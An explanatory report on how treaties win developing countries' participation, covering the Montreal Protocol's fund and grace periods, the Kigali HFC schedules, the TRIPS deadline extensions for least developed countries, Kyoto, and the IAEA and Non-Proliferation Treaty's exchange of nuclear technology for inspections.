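The fund's founders also tied its size to its membership. They set the budget for 1991–1993 at $160 million and allowed it to rise by up to $80 million when more countries joined. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, similarly pledged at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Tieszen cites an evaluation for the World Bank that found China and India had made ratification conditional on the commitment to raise the budget to as much as $240 million. The arrangement was sensible because donors did not have to raise money for countries that might never join, and a country still deciding could see how much money its own entry would release.

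### The two accessions

China deposited its instrument of accession on 14 June 1991, less than a year after the London meeting. When the members met in Nairobi five days later, they added $20 million to the fund's budget for each of the next two years, raising the three-year total to $200 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). India attended the Nairobi meeting as a non-member and joined in 1992.

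The two countries expected to spend far more than these amounts. Tieszen reports early estimates of $1.4 billion for China and almost $2 billion for India. Neither government can have joined for a share of $240 million alone. The valuable part of the offer was the open-ended promise to meet all agreed costs.

### How much of the decision was due to the money

The fund added an inducement to join, the trade ban made staying out worse, and new substitutes made membership cheaper. All three came within a few years of each other, so it is difficult to separate their effects.

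The ban, as members rewrote it in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), required them to stop imports of CFCs and halons from non-members from January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993. Members would also draw up a list of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators, and refuse to import those too.

DeSombre doubts that the trade ban could have moved China or India. A country that only used CFCs had to join to be sure of its supply, but one that made its own could keep producing them and sell to other countries outside the treaty. The ban would then have encouraged a rival trading bloc. China and India did stay out while the treaty had the ban but not the fund.

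That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ban on exports to non-members had not yet begun. China was also more exposed to trade restrictions than DeSombre implies. Zhao and Ortolano report that it imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991. It also exported refrigerators, which is why the ministry in charge of refrigerator manufacturers wanted to ratify.

Cheaper substitutes probably did more to speed up the later phase-out than to persuade governments to sign. DeSombre rejects the common belief that industry had replacements ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest American producer, had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986. In 1988 companies announced competitively priced substitutes for electronics and food packaging, but many others sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. A government deciding in 1990 could therefore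 expect replacements to exist, but not to be cheap.

Domestic interests pulled the two countries in different directions, as Pfluger's comparison and the Chinese interviews show.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| CFC supply | Imported a large share | Made its own and exported some |
| Goods containing CFCs | Exported refrigerators | Exported few |
| Main users | Large exporters and small domestic firms | Two-thirds small or informal firms |
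| Environment ministry or agency | Wanted to run the programme | Thought the phase-out costly and unpopular |
| Scientists | Pressed for action | Preferred to work on local pollution |

In China, the State Planning Commission objected that the country lacked the money and technology to switch. The chemical industry's ministry, whose factories were mostly new, also objected. The fund directly addressed the commission's objection. Zhao and Ortolano conclude that the fund was a driving force behind ratification, though China also wanted to look cooperative and keep up with foreign technology. Their evidence comes largely from interviews in 1997 with officials, some of whom worked for the environment agency. The agency had gained staff, equipment and influence by managing the fund's projects, so these officials had reason to rate the fund highly. But the ministries had decided not to sign without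 aid before the agency made those gains.

India is in one way a better test than China, because hardly anyone there wanted to join. Pfluger concludes that financial aid and technology, together with the threat of sanctions, outweighed everything else for both governments. But this cost-benefit analysis has no figures, so it cannot show how much the aid, the technology and the threat each contributed. India also decided after China had joined. China's entry removed the largest possible partner for trade outside the treaty, so the money that attracted China may have made the trade ban more effective against India.

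Barrett's 2003 book on environmental treaties, which Pfluger draws on, gives the most convincing explanation. It qualifies the earlier finding that payments work between very unequal countries, because the payments will probably also need a threat behind them, such as a trade ban. The ozone case is consistent with this. By 1990 the ban alone had not brought in China or India, and nobody has tested what the fund would have achieved without the ban.

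### Slow payment and India's complaints

The money arrived late from the beginning. By June 1991 the fund had received only $12.7 million, less than a quarter of what members owed for the year. A British minister told Parliament that the members had approved over $9 million of projects for that year (Hansard, 1991). In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects, and China offered to wait so that other countries could be paid first. Some experts cited by Zhao and Ortolano believe that donors slowed their contributions because they had got what they wanted once the developing countries ratified.

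India was especially dissatisfied. In June 1995 the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth reported in *The phase continues* that the country had received just over $10 million but had expected $2 billion. The magazine also complained that industrialized countries were trying to stop India's four producers from exporting CFCs to other developing countries, while their own companies kept a quota for sales to those countries.

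Two years later the Indian environmentalist Ashok Khosla set out the case in more detail at the treaty's tenth anniversary. Khosla, in *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, put the net cost of India's programme at about $1.6 billion. The fund had approved $24 million over four years and India had received $18 million. He made three main complaints:

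- The definition of incremental cost was too narrow. It left out business closures and the effects on suppliers and customers, which together were often ten times the direct cost.
- Even minor decisions went back and forth between the company, the government, the agency and the fund, and the delays cost the applicants money.
- Indian producers could not get a licence to make HFC-134a, the main substitute for CFCs in refrigerators. Without a licence they could not even apply for money to convert their plants.

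The licence complaint is the most serious, because the treaty had promised something governments could not deliver. The fund could pay a royalty, but it could not make a company sell a licence to a future competitor. The complaint about incremental cost is harder to judge. Indirect losses are real, but they are the easiest to inflate, and no donor would have signed a promise to cover all of them. India's first binding limit, a freeze on CFCs, did not start until July 1999, so although the fund was far behind on paying for the whole phase-out in 1997, most of the phase-out was not yet due.

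### How payment encouraged production, and the return of CFC-11

The fund gave recipients a reason to increase their CFC use before cutting it. The treaty based each country's freeze on its average use in 1995–1997, so a country that used more in those years could use more afterwards. Its government could also expect the fund to pay for converting any factories it added. According to DeSombre, China applied in 1996 for money to convert one halon plant while building others. The committee refused, and it made plants built after August 1995 ineligible. Credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, later created a similar incentive.

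China also missed its own targets for 1996, producing 94% more of the chemicals than planned and using 65% more. Zhao and Ortolano blame weak administration more than bad faith. The environment agency had little experience of running projects and kept local environmental bureaus out of them, so nobody enforced the rules locally. Industrial ministries had an incentive to overstate their use of the chemicals to qualify for more money. More than a thousand small foam manufacturers received nothing from the fund, and many had never heard of it or of the limits on CFCs. After 1997 the agency brought in the local bureaus, and China met the 1999 freeze.

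China had officially ended CFC production by 2010, the deadline for all developing countries, but CFC use later returned in its foam industry. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11, once used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. The increase was about 13,000 tonnes a year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China tightened enforcement, and emissions from the region soon fell back to their earlier level.

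The fund pays for a conversion once, but a company that goes back to the old chemical saves money every year. Withholding future grants would punish the government, while the companies that cheat may have already spent their grants or never received one. Payment had secured China's membership and its official policy, but thousands of small users still had to be inspected. Scientists discovered the violation by measuring the air, not through national reporting, and only because there happened to be stations downwind. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed building more stations in regions that lack them but could not agree on how to operate them.

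### What the money achieved

By early 1999 donors had contributed more than $847 million and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. China received by far the most, $851 million by July 2009, or a third of all the money. India came second. The Ozone Secretariat, which services the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The fund was responsible for only part of this, since industrialized countries paid to eliminate their own, much larger share, but developing countries would have found it much harder to eliminate theirs without the fund.

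The fund now works mainly on two later families of refrigerants. One of them, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), does not harm ozone but warms the climate. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier years. Their expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum was 41–57% of the estimate. Donors were thrifty, but the large sum left unspent suggests slow projects were also a problem.

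### Why this case was favorable

A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments could control production at a small number of plants, even though there were thousands of users. The worst compliance failures came from small foam makers, who were much harder to find and pay.

The cost was also limited, because most of the expense ended once one set of chemicals had replaced another. Households did not have to live differently, since few people care which coolant is in their refrigerator. Pfluger adds that every country had the same final target, zero, so nobody had to negotiate permanent national quotas, as they would for greenhouse gases.

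Substitutes arrived quickly once companies knew that regulation was coming, often from the same firms that had made CFCs. The fund spent much of its money on equipment, chemicals and expertise from industrialized countries. Donor governments were therefore partly paying their own companies, which made the contributions easier to defend at home.

China's response to a later amendment shows how much the substitutes mattered. In 1992 the members extended the treaty to methyl bromide, a pesticide that works on many crops and pests. The alternatives were more specialized, and China wanted to test them in its own soils and climate. Its environment agency favored ratification, but the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly opposed it. The fund would not pay for more demonstration projects until China ratified, but China wanted to see such projects work first. A decade after the amendment,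 China still had not ratified it.

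## More time to comply: grace periods and separate schedules

The Montreal Protocol offered developing countries a ten-year grace period before it offered them money. The grace period was not enough to bring in China and India, but negotiators still use grace periods, both in the ozone regime and elsewhere.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a factory owner must spend 100 on machines that run on a substitute chemical. If the owner can wait ten years, the money can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the present value of the cost falls from 100 to about 61 (100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰). At 10%, which may be more realistic where capital is scarce, it falls to about 39.

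The cost of complying may also fall over time, because substitutes often get cheaper and owners have to replace worn-out machines anyway.

| When the owner complies | Extra cost at the time | Present value at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 |
| In ten years, at the same price | 100 | 61 |
| In ten years, when the new machines cost 60 | 60 | 37 |
| The same, but the owner would have spent 50 on ordinary machines anyway | 10 | 6 |

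The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a grace period because they needed time to find money and introduce new technology, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*.

Growth can cancel the gain from delay. If the owner adds machines at 5% a year during the ten-year wait, it will have 63% more to convert, and at an unchanged price per machine the present value of the cost is back at 100. Delay also helps less with costs that never end. At a 5% discount rate, a cost of 10 a year forever has a present value of 200, and a ten-year delay removes only 77 of that. When the ten years end, another ten-year delay would again be worth 77, so the state has as much reason to ask for one as it did the first time.

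### Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol

Article 5 gives the ten-year delay to any country that the members class as developing and that was under the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined or at any later time before 1999. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, the country must stay under that limit during the delay, and its later cuts are measured from the limit or its 1995–1997 average, whichever is lower.

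| CFC limits | Industrialized countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–1997 |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Intermediate cuts | 75% in 1994 | 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007 |
| Complete phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

A copy of the treaty's schedule by the blogger dramarnathgiri (2013) lists the later dates for developing countries. Their ten extra years are counted from the dates in the timetable that members adopted in London in 1990. Industrialized members then moved their own phase-out up to 1996, so the final gap was fourteen years.

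Countries that kept using CFCs also needed suppliers. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows that industrialized members could keep producing CFCs after 1996, at up to 15% of their 1986 output, to meet developing countries' basic needs. The delay for developing countries therefore weakened the limits on industrialized countries too.

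Members wrote a separate schedule for each later family of chemicals. Developing countries had to freeze their use of HCFCs, the interim replacements for CFCs, in 2013. They had to cut it by 67.5% by 2025 and must end it in 2030, except for a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment.

### The two Kigali schedules

In 2016 the members met in Kigali to limit HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. Developing countries disagreed about when they should freeze their use of HFCs. That July, according to a comparison by the Shakti Foundation, the Latin American and Pacific island states wanted the freeze in 2021, as did the EU and other rich countries. China proposed 2025 or 2026, and India proposed 2031.

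The members settled the matter by dividing the developing countries in two, with the dates listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F*.

| HFC limits | Most industrialized countries | Most developing countries, including China | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average HFC use in | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| plus this share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
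| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Further cuts | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states also got a larger HCFC allowance than other industrialized countries and gentler first cuts.

The official reason for the later schedule was that some substitutes worked less well in very hot countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft review of the first ten years. This cannot be the whole explanation, because India does not meet the members' own definition of a hot country, although parts of it are hot enough. The members also asked their expert panel whether the 2028 freeze should be delayed by another two years. Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni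 (2024) reported in *2024 Progress Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* that the two groups of developing countries differed on only one of the criteria, whether substitutes had been technically proven in local conditions. The later dates were probably, in part, a concession to win India's agreement.

The ten countries were still slow to ratify. By April 2024 only India and the United Arab Emirates had ratified. Bahrain followed that July, and Saudi Arabia and Pakistan in 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*. A state whose first limit is years away has little reason to hurry. Still, India had asked for its freeze to start in 2031, so it might well have refused one in 2024. And by July 2026 the amendment had 173 members out of a possible 198.

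The last step on the later schedule seems vulnerable to delay. India and the other countries in its group can still use 70% of their baseline in 2046 but only 15% in 2047, so they will have a strong reason to ask for more time.

### Growth during the delay

A grace period lets a country build more of the equipment it will later have to replace. HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year when the members met in Kigali, and at 10% a year, use doubles in a little over seven years.

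The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person did little to prevent this with CFCs. Down To Earth's *Ozone protection* (1999) reported that India produced 24,000 tonnes in 1997 and used 7,000 tonnes at home. Domestic use was therefore about 0.007 kilograms per person in a population of nearly a billion, or roughly a fortieth of the ceiling. The freeze mattered far more, and 1997 was one of the years that determined its level.

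Setting a country's baseline from its use in future years rewards it for using more in those years. Under the later Kigali schedule, one extra tonne used in 2024 raises a country's baseline by a third of a tonne, which allows it about 5.3 more tonnes in total between 2028 and 2046. The campaign group EIA (2026) found that the United Arab Emirates used HFCs equivalent to 149 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, over 20% more than India and Brazil combined. Companies may have been building up stocks or replacing HCFCs, so the figure does not prove that anyone was inflating the baseline, but the country will benefit either way.

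The HCFC allowance, meant to leave room for companies that switch from HCFCs to HFCs, has added more slack. It adds 65% of a country's HCFC baseline to its HFC baseline, but countries on the earlier schedule were using only 41% of their HCFC baseline on average in 2020–2022. As a result, 69 of the 84 national plans approved so far set a 2029 target above the country's average HFC use in 2020–2022. Brazil's proposed target is 10% below its official HFC baseline but 50% above what it used in 2024.

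This makes the regime's early success harder to judge. The Ozone Secretariat reports that nearly all the countries due to freeze in 2024 did so, and that developing countries' total use has fallen since 2022. But 2022 was the last baseline year for most of them, so companies had a reason to buy early. EIA lists five countries above their limits, all small users. They exceeded their limits by between 19% (Mongolia) and 343% (Mali).

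Negotiators could prevent most of this by choosing baseline years that have already passed, as they did for industrialized countries at Kigali. Fast-growing poor countries resist that because it would hold them to a low level of use. A cap set close to actual use, with a little room for growth, would be a reasonable compromise.

### The WTO's moving deadline for patents

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, requires members to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks. It took effect in January 1995. All members got one year to comply, and developing countries got four more. The least developed countries (LDCs), a UN category for the poorest and most vulnerable states, got until January 2006. They still had to follow the rules against discriminating between foreigners straight away.

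The delay was one of several inducements. According to *After the second extension of the transition period for LDCs* (Hold and Mercurio, 2013), rich countries also offered better access to their markets for farm goods and textiles, promised technology, and threatened unilateral trade sanctions. The delay let the poorest members sign at no immediate cost, but it is impossible to say how much it contributed to their decision.

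The WTO has since extended the deadline three times:

- In 2005 it moved the date to July 2013. In return, the LDCs undertook not to weaken the laws they already had, according to *WTO extends intellectual property deadline* (2005).
- In 2013 it moved the date to July 2021.
- In 2021 it moved the date to July 2034, or to the day a country leaves the LDC category if that comes first. In the Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period under Article 66.1* (2021), the LDCs merely express their "determination" to preserve the progress they have made, and they keep the right to ask for more time.

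The ten-year delay has thus grown to more than 38 years. The agreement made this likely. Under its text, quoted by the Geneva Graduate Institute (2021), the WTO's council "shall" grant an extension when an LDC makes a properly reasoned request, so rich members can bargain over the length but can hardly refuse. In 2021 the United States and the EU resisted such a long extension, according to The Business Standard's *TRIPS transition for LDCs extended by 13 years*. The South Centre (2021), an organization of developing countries, regretted that the LDCs had not got all they asked for.

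The extra time did not lead to much preparation either. In 2005 the WTO asked each LDC to list the help it needed to comply, and by July 2013 only eight of 34 had done so. Patents also bring a yearly expense in higher prices for protected medicines and software, and no cheaper way to comply will appear while a country waits.

Deadlines in the ozone regime are harder to move. If consensus fails, changing a schedule takes the same double majority as a decision of the fund's committee, so the countries that benefit from a delay cannot extend it alone. The pandemic reduced HFC use in 2020–2022, which left some countries with unusually low baselines. According to the Brazilian refrigeration association ABRAVA (2023), members agreed in 2023 not to penalize eight listed countries if they missed their targets, but left the baseline formula and the dates unchanged, so other countries got no extra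 time.

### Kyoto's exemption and the US Senate

The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries from emission limits instead of giving them a later deadline. The 1992 UN climate convention had listed the industrialized countries in its Annex I, and at the time these countries produced two-thirds of greenhouse gas emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). In 1995 governments agreed in the Berlin Mandate that the next treaty would contain no new commitments for developing countries. Kyoto therefore set limits only for the industrialized countries, which had to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels on average, with a target of 7% for the United States.

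In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, as Biniaz recalls in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel*. The resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), opposed any treaty that limited industrialized countries' emissions unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The Senate named China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea, and warned that developing countries' emissions could overtake industrialized countries' as early as 2015. The State Department had proposed to start discussing limits for developing countries only after Kyoto.

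Ten extra years before any limit applied would not have satisfied the Senate, because its resolution demanded commitments in the same period. An immediate cap on growth followed by later cuts, as under the Montreal Protocol, might have met that condition. But the resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, and many senators expected Kyoto to do so whatever China promised. The United States never ratified Kyoto. The exemption gave opponents an argument against it, and no senator had voted against the resolution that made this argument.

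The Kigali Amendment allows a rough comparison with Kyoto, since it gave China a later but definite schedule. In September 2022 the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two-thirds it needed. John Barrasso, a Republican who voted against it, complained that it put the United States at a disadvantage to China for ten more years (Wolfson 2022, *Barrasso Scores Victory With Amendment That Prevents China From Receiving Preferential Status*). Supporters expected American manufacturers to gain exports, which few had expected from Kyoto, so the dates alone do not explain the different result. As a condition of approval, the Senate also required the State Department to propose removing China from the ozone treaty's list of developing countries (Congressional Record 2022).

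### Countries that outgrow their category

China asked the other members to strike that proposal from the agenda of their October 2023 meeting. It called the proposal an attempt to politicize the treaty, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023). The members did not resolve the question, and China kept its status.

A country does not automatically lose its Article 5 status by becoming rich, because the test measures CFC and halon use before 1999. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates still count as developing countries under the treaty, although they do not ask the fund for money. In the WTO, countries generally decide for themselves whether they are developing.

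The LDC category does have a graduation rule. A UN committee checks countries against thresholds for income, health and education, and vulnerability, and the General Assembly sets a leaving date for those that qualify. According to the consultancy LightCastle Partners (2026), Bangladesh meets all three thresholds, with an income of $2,921 per person against a required $1,346.

Bangladesh was due to graduate on 24 November 2026, after a two-year delay for the pandemic. In February its new government asked for three more years. Exporters feared losing duty-free access to Europe, and the drug and garment industries wanted time to prepare. The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) reported that the UN committee accepted the case for an extension but preferred a shorter one. On 29 October the General Assembly granted the full three years, and gave Nepal the same. No country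 spoke against it, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh's LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026), and the EU, France and Canada supported the extension while urging Bangladesh to continue its reforms.

The graduation rule has still been a stricter limit than Article 5, because Bangladesh had to make a case and accept a new date. But countries that meet the thresholds do not graduate automatically, and governments that vote on an extension have little to gain by opposing it. Because the TRIPS delay lasts as long as a country remains an LDC, the vote also moved Bangladesh's general deadline for complying with TRIPS to November 2029.

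## Technology in exchange for inspections: Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Money and extra time make a treaty easier to comply with, but they do little to persuade a government that does not want foreign inspectors in its laboratories. The founders of the nuclear regime offered such governments reactors, fuel and training. Many countries badly wanted these in the 1950s, but some of the technology also helps in making bombs.

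### Eisenhower's offer

On 8 December 1953 the American president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly. Under the plan in his speech, *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), the nuclear powers would donate uranium and other fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, from their stockpiles. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for medicine, farming and, above all, generating electricity in countries short of power.

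Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the American nuclear monopoly had ended and that nuclear knowledge would spread to other states, "possibly all others". Donations of nuclear material would shrink the stockpiles available for bombs. They could also start small, without the worldwide inspection system over which earlier talks had failed.

Competition with the Soviet Union soon became another motive. According to David Fischer's history of the IAEA, the United States and the Soviet Union both began offering research reactors to allies and developing countries. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviets were first to bring nuclear power to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle".

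The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread stockpiles of weapons-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to tell the secretary of state that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how Washington would prevent this, Smith and his colleagues could answer only that "ways could be found".

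By 1956 American officials shared the worry. One task force estimated that a medium-sized chemical plant, probably one for extracting plutonium, would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the United States should withdraw the offer and concluded that it should not, because Eisenhower would lose face and other suppliers would sell the same technology with fewer conditions.

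### The IAEA's statute and India's objections

The United States drafted the IAEA's statute with Britain, France, Canada and four other uranium producers. The Soviet Union agreed to take part in July 1955, and in February 1956 it joined the drafting group with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India. The statute tasked the agency with both promoting nuclear energy and ensuring that its help served no military purpose. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, consider whether the same combination could work for AI.

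James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation, wrote in his April 1956 *Report by the Chairman of the Delegation at the Working-Level Meetings* that the only specific commitment of a member of the agency was to pay a small share of the administrative budget. He explained that the major suppliers did not have to provide fissile material or accept inspections, and that other members had to accept safeguards only if they took the agency's help. The founders therefore offered technology in exchange for inspections project by project, and a state could join without accepting either.

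India's main negotiators were the diplomat Arthur Lall and Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran the country's nuclear programme. India wanted to postpone the subject of safeguards until the agency was negotiating with individual governments. It also had several specific objections:

- Safeguards on natural uranium would favor countries that had their own deposits. India planned to use natural uranium in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada was supplying.
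- Safeguards would apply to the plutonium made from supplied fuel, then to whatever India made with that plutonium, and so on. A country that accepted help at the start might never be free of inspectors.
- The agency could require a country to deposit surplus plutonium with it. Bhabha argued that this would let the governing board, "23 gentlemen in Vienna", dominate the countries that received help.

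Several other developing countries compared the safeguards to neo-colonialism. France also opposed safeguards on uranium, partly because it resented American attempts to stop it from getting a bomb.

The United States, Britain and Canada conceded little on inspections. India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", and the French and Swiss found a compromise on plutonium. Wadsworth had advised the United States to keep some bargaining power over India by not saying in advance how much material it would donate. The United States announced its offer of 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 only when the conference on the statute ended in October 1956.

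The founders were more generous with seats and promises of assistance. India proposed the formula for the 23-member board, which gave India a lasting seat. The five states most advanced in nuclear technology would hold nearly permanent seats, as would the most advanced state in each region that the five did not cover. The second group was understood to mean Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Three more seats went to smaller uranium producers and a supplier of technical assistance, and the members elected the remaining ten. Poland added a clause on training scientists, and Brazil added one on helping members find finance.

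These concessions dealt with the objection that others had written the rules, and India joined in 1957. But they did not change India's view of safeguards, and membership did not require it to accept any.

Thailand, probably at American prompting, proposed a late amendment that would also allow the agency to apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Some delegates found this naive because they thought no sensible government would ask. The clause turned out to matter more than any of India's amendments, because it later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

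### Why the agency supplied so little

Eisenhower had imagined the IAEA as a bank for nuclear material. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, but by 1957 it had no prospect of carrying out any of them soon.

The United States had already begun supplying countries directly. It had agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. Many members of Congress preferred direct deals because they could decide who received American material and keep it from the Soviet bloc. Buyers also usually found it simpler to deal with the manufacturer. Only two power reactors were ever supplied through the agency, one to Mexico and one to Yugoslavia. Both governments wanted to distance themselves on paper from the real supplier, and the agency's part was a formality.

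American agreements included safeguards that the United States planned to hand over to the IAEA. The Soviet Union did not require inspections, but it made buyers promise peaceful use and send back their used fuel, which contains plutonium.

Competition between the superpowers made it harder to exchange technology for restraint, because a state that could get a reactor from either one as a diplomatic favor had less reason to accept strict conditions. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found strong evidence that suppliers acted from political motives, such as strengthening friendly governments, and very little that norms against proliferation guided them.

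### What the 1968 treaty gives and takes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. According to *The Nuclear Club*, the group closed to new entrants on New Year's Day 1967, because only states that had tested a weapon before then qualified. Other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

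| Article | What it does | Who gives something up |
|---|---|---|
| II | Bans non-nuclear members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear members |
| III | Requires them to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and requires every member to export only under safeguards | Non-nuclear members; exporters to a lesser extent |
| IV | Affirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy and tells members to help one another use it | Suppliers, in principle |
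| VI | Tells all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament | Mainly the nuclear-weapon states |

The non-nuclear states made precise promises that inspectors can check, but the promises they received in return have no quantities or deadlines. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2000), Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, described the bargain as a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for a commitment by the nuclear states to give theirs up eventually. Article VI is weaker, since it requires negotiations on disarmament but not disarmament itself.

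Both developing and industrial states pushed for Article IV. Mexico wanted to require advanced countries to help the others. West Germany, Italy and Japan feared for their nuclear industries, because inspectors would see their plants but not those of American competitors. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson partly addressed this concern by offering to open American civilian plants to IAEA safeguards. The United States gave up little, since it was allowed to have weapons and inspectors had no diversion to prevent there, but the offer put American companies on more equal terms with their foreign competitors.

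Governments still disagree about what Article IV of the treaty means. It recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "in conformity with" the ban on acquiring weapons, and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Iran and many developing countries have read this as covering every civilian technology, including enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. The United States and some other suppliers reply that the right depends on compliance and that no supplier has to sell any particular item.

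The disagreement is important because enriching uranium for power stations involves most of the work of enriching it for bombs. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel at 3–5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Enriching natural uranium to 4% takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that the main suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that did not already have it, but the suppliers did not reach agreement. The Obama administration instead tried to attach similar conditions to some of its bilateral deals, and the United Arab Emirates gave up both technologies in a 2009 agreement. Such restrictions make Article IV safer but less valuable to the states that signed the treaty partly because of it.

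### The technical cooperation programme

The IAEA's own assistance consists mostly of training, expert visits, fellowships and equipment. Its statute did not explicitly provide for a technical assistance programme, but the agency had a full one by 1959. The programme was worth about $60 million a year in the mid-1990s. In the early 2020s, members aimed to contribute about €90 million a year, which is no more than in the 1990s after inflation. Spread across the roughly 150 countries and territories in the programme, that is an average of about €600,000 each per year. The ozone fund's annual budget for 2027–2029 is more than twice as large as the IAEA programme's.

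Much of the money goes to useful projects in cancer treatment, farming and radiation safety, but a government seems unlikely to give up a serious weapons programme for €600,000 a year. The assistance is also open to all IAEA members, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which have not joined the NPT.

The way members pay also favors inspections over assistance. The regular budget, to which every member must contribute, covers most of the cost of safeguards, while technical cooperation depends on voluntary contributions.

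### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

Molotov's objection went untested for decades because researchers lacked good data on which countries had received what nuclear help. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compared records of civilian nuclear agreements with records of which countries later began weapons programmes or built a bomb. He found that even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, made both outcomes more likely. He argues that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper and builds expertise, and that it most tempts governments that also face military threats.

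Matthew Kroenig's study from the same year looked only at sensitive assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Israel is a clear example. After the Suez crisis of 1956, France agreed to provide it with the Dimona reactor and reprocessing technology.

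The IAEA's own programme has also come under suspicion. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined the agency's projects since 1972 and found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as work on processing uranium, were more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for the agency, but it supports distinguishing between kinds of aid more than opposing all of it, because supplying a radiotherapy machine does not teach a state how to make nuclear fuel.

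*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a reply to Fuhrmann. The main difficulty in this research is establishing causation. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, so the help may be a sign of its intentions rather than their cause. Researchers can control for wealth and military threats, but not for secret plans. They also have few cases to study, since only ten states have built nuclear weapons.

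Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. Miller argues that a power programme adds to a country's technical ability, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and lets foreign suppliers respond by cutting off supplies.

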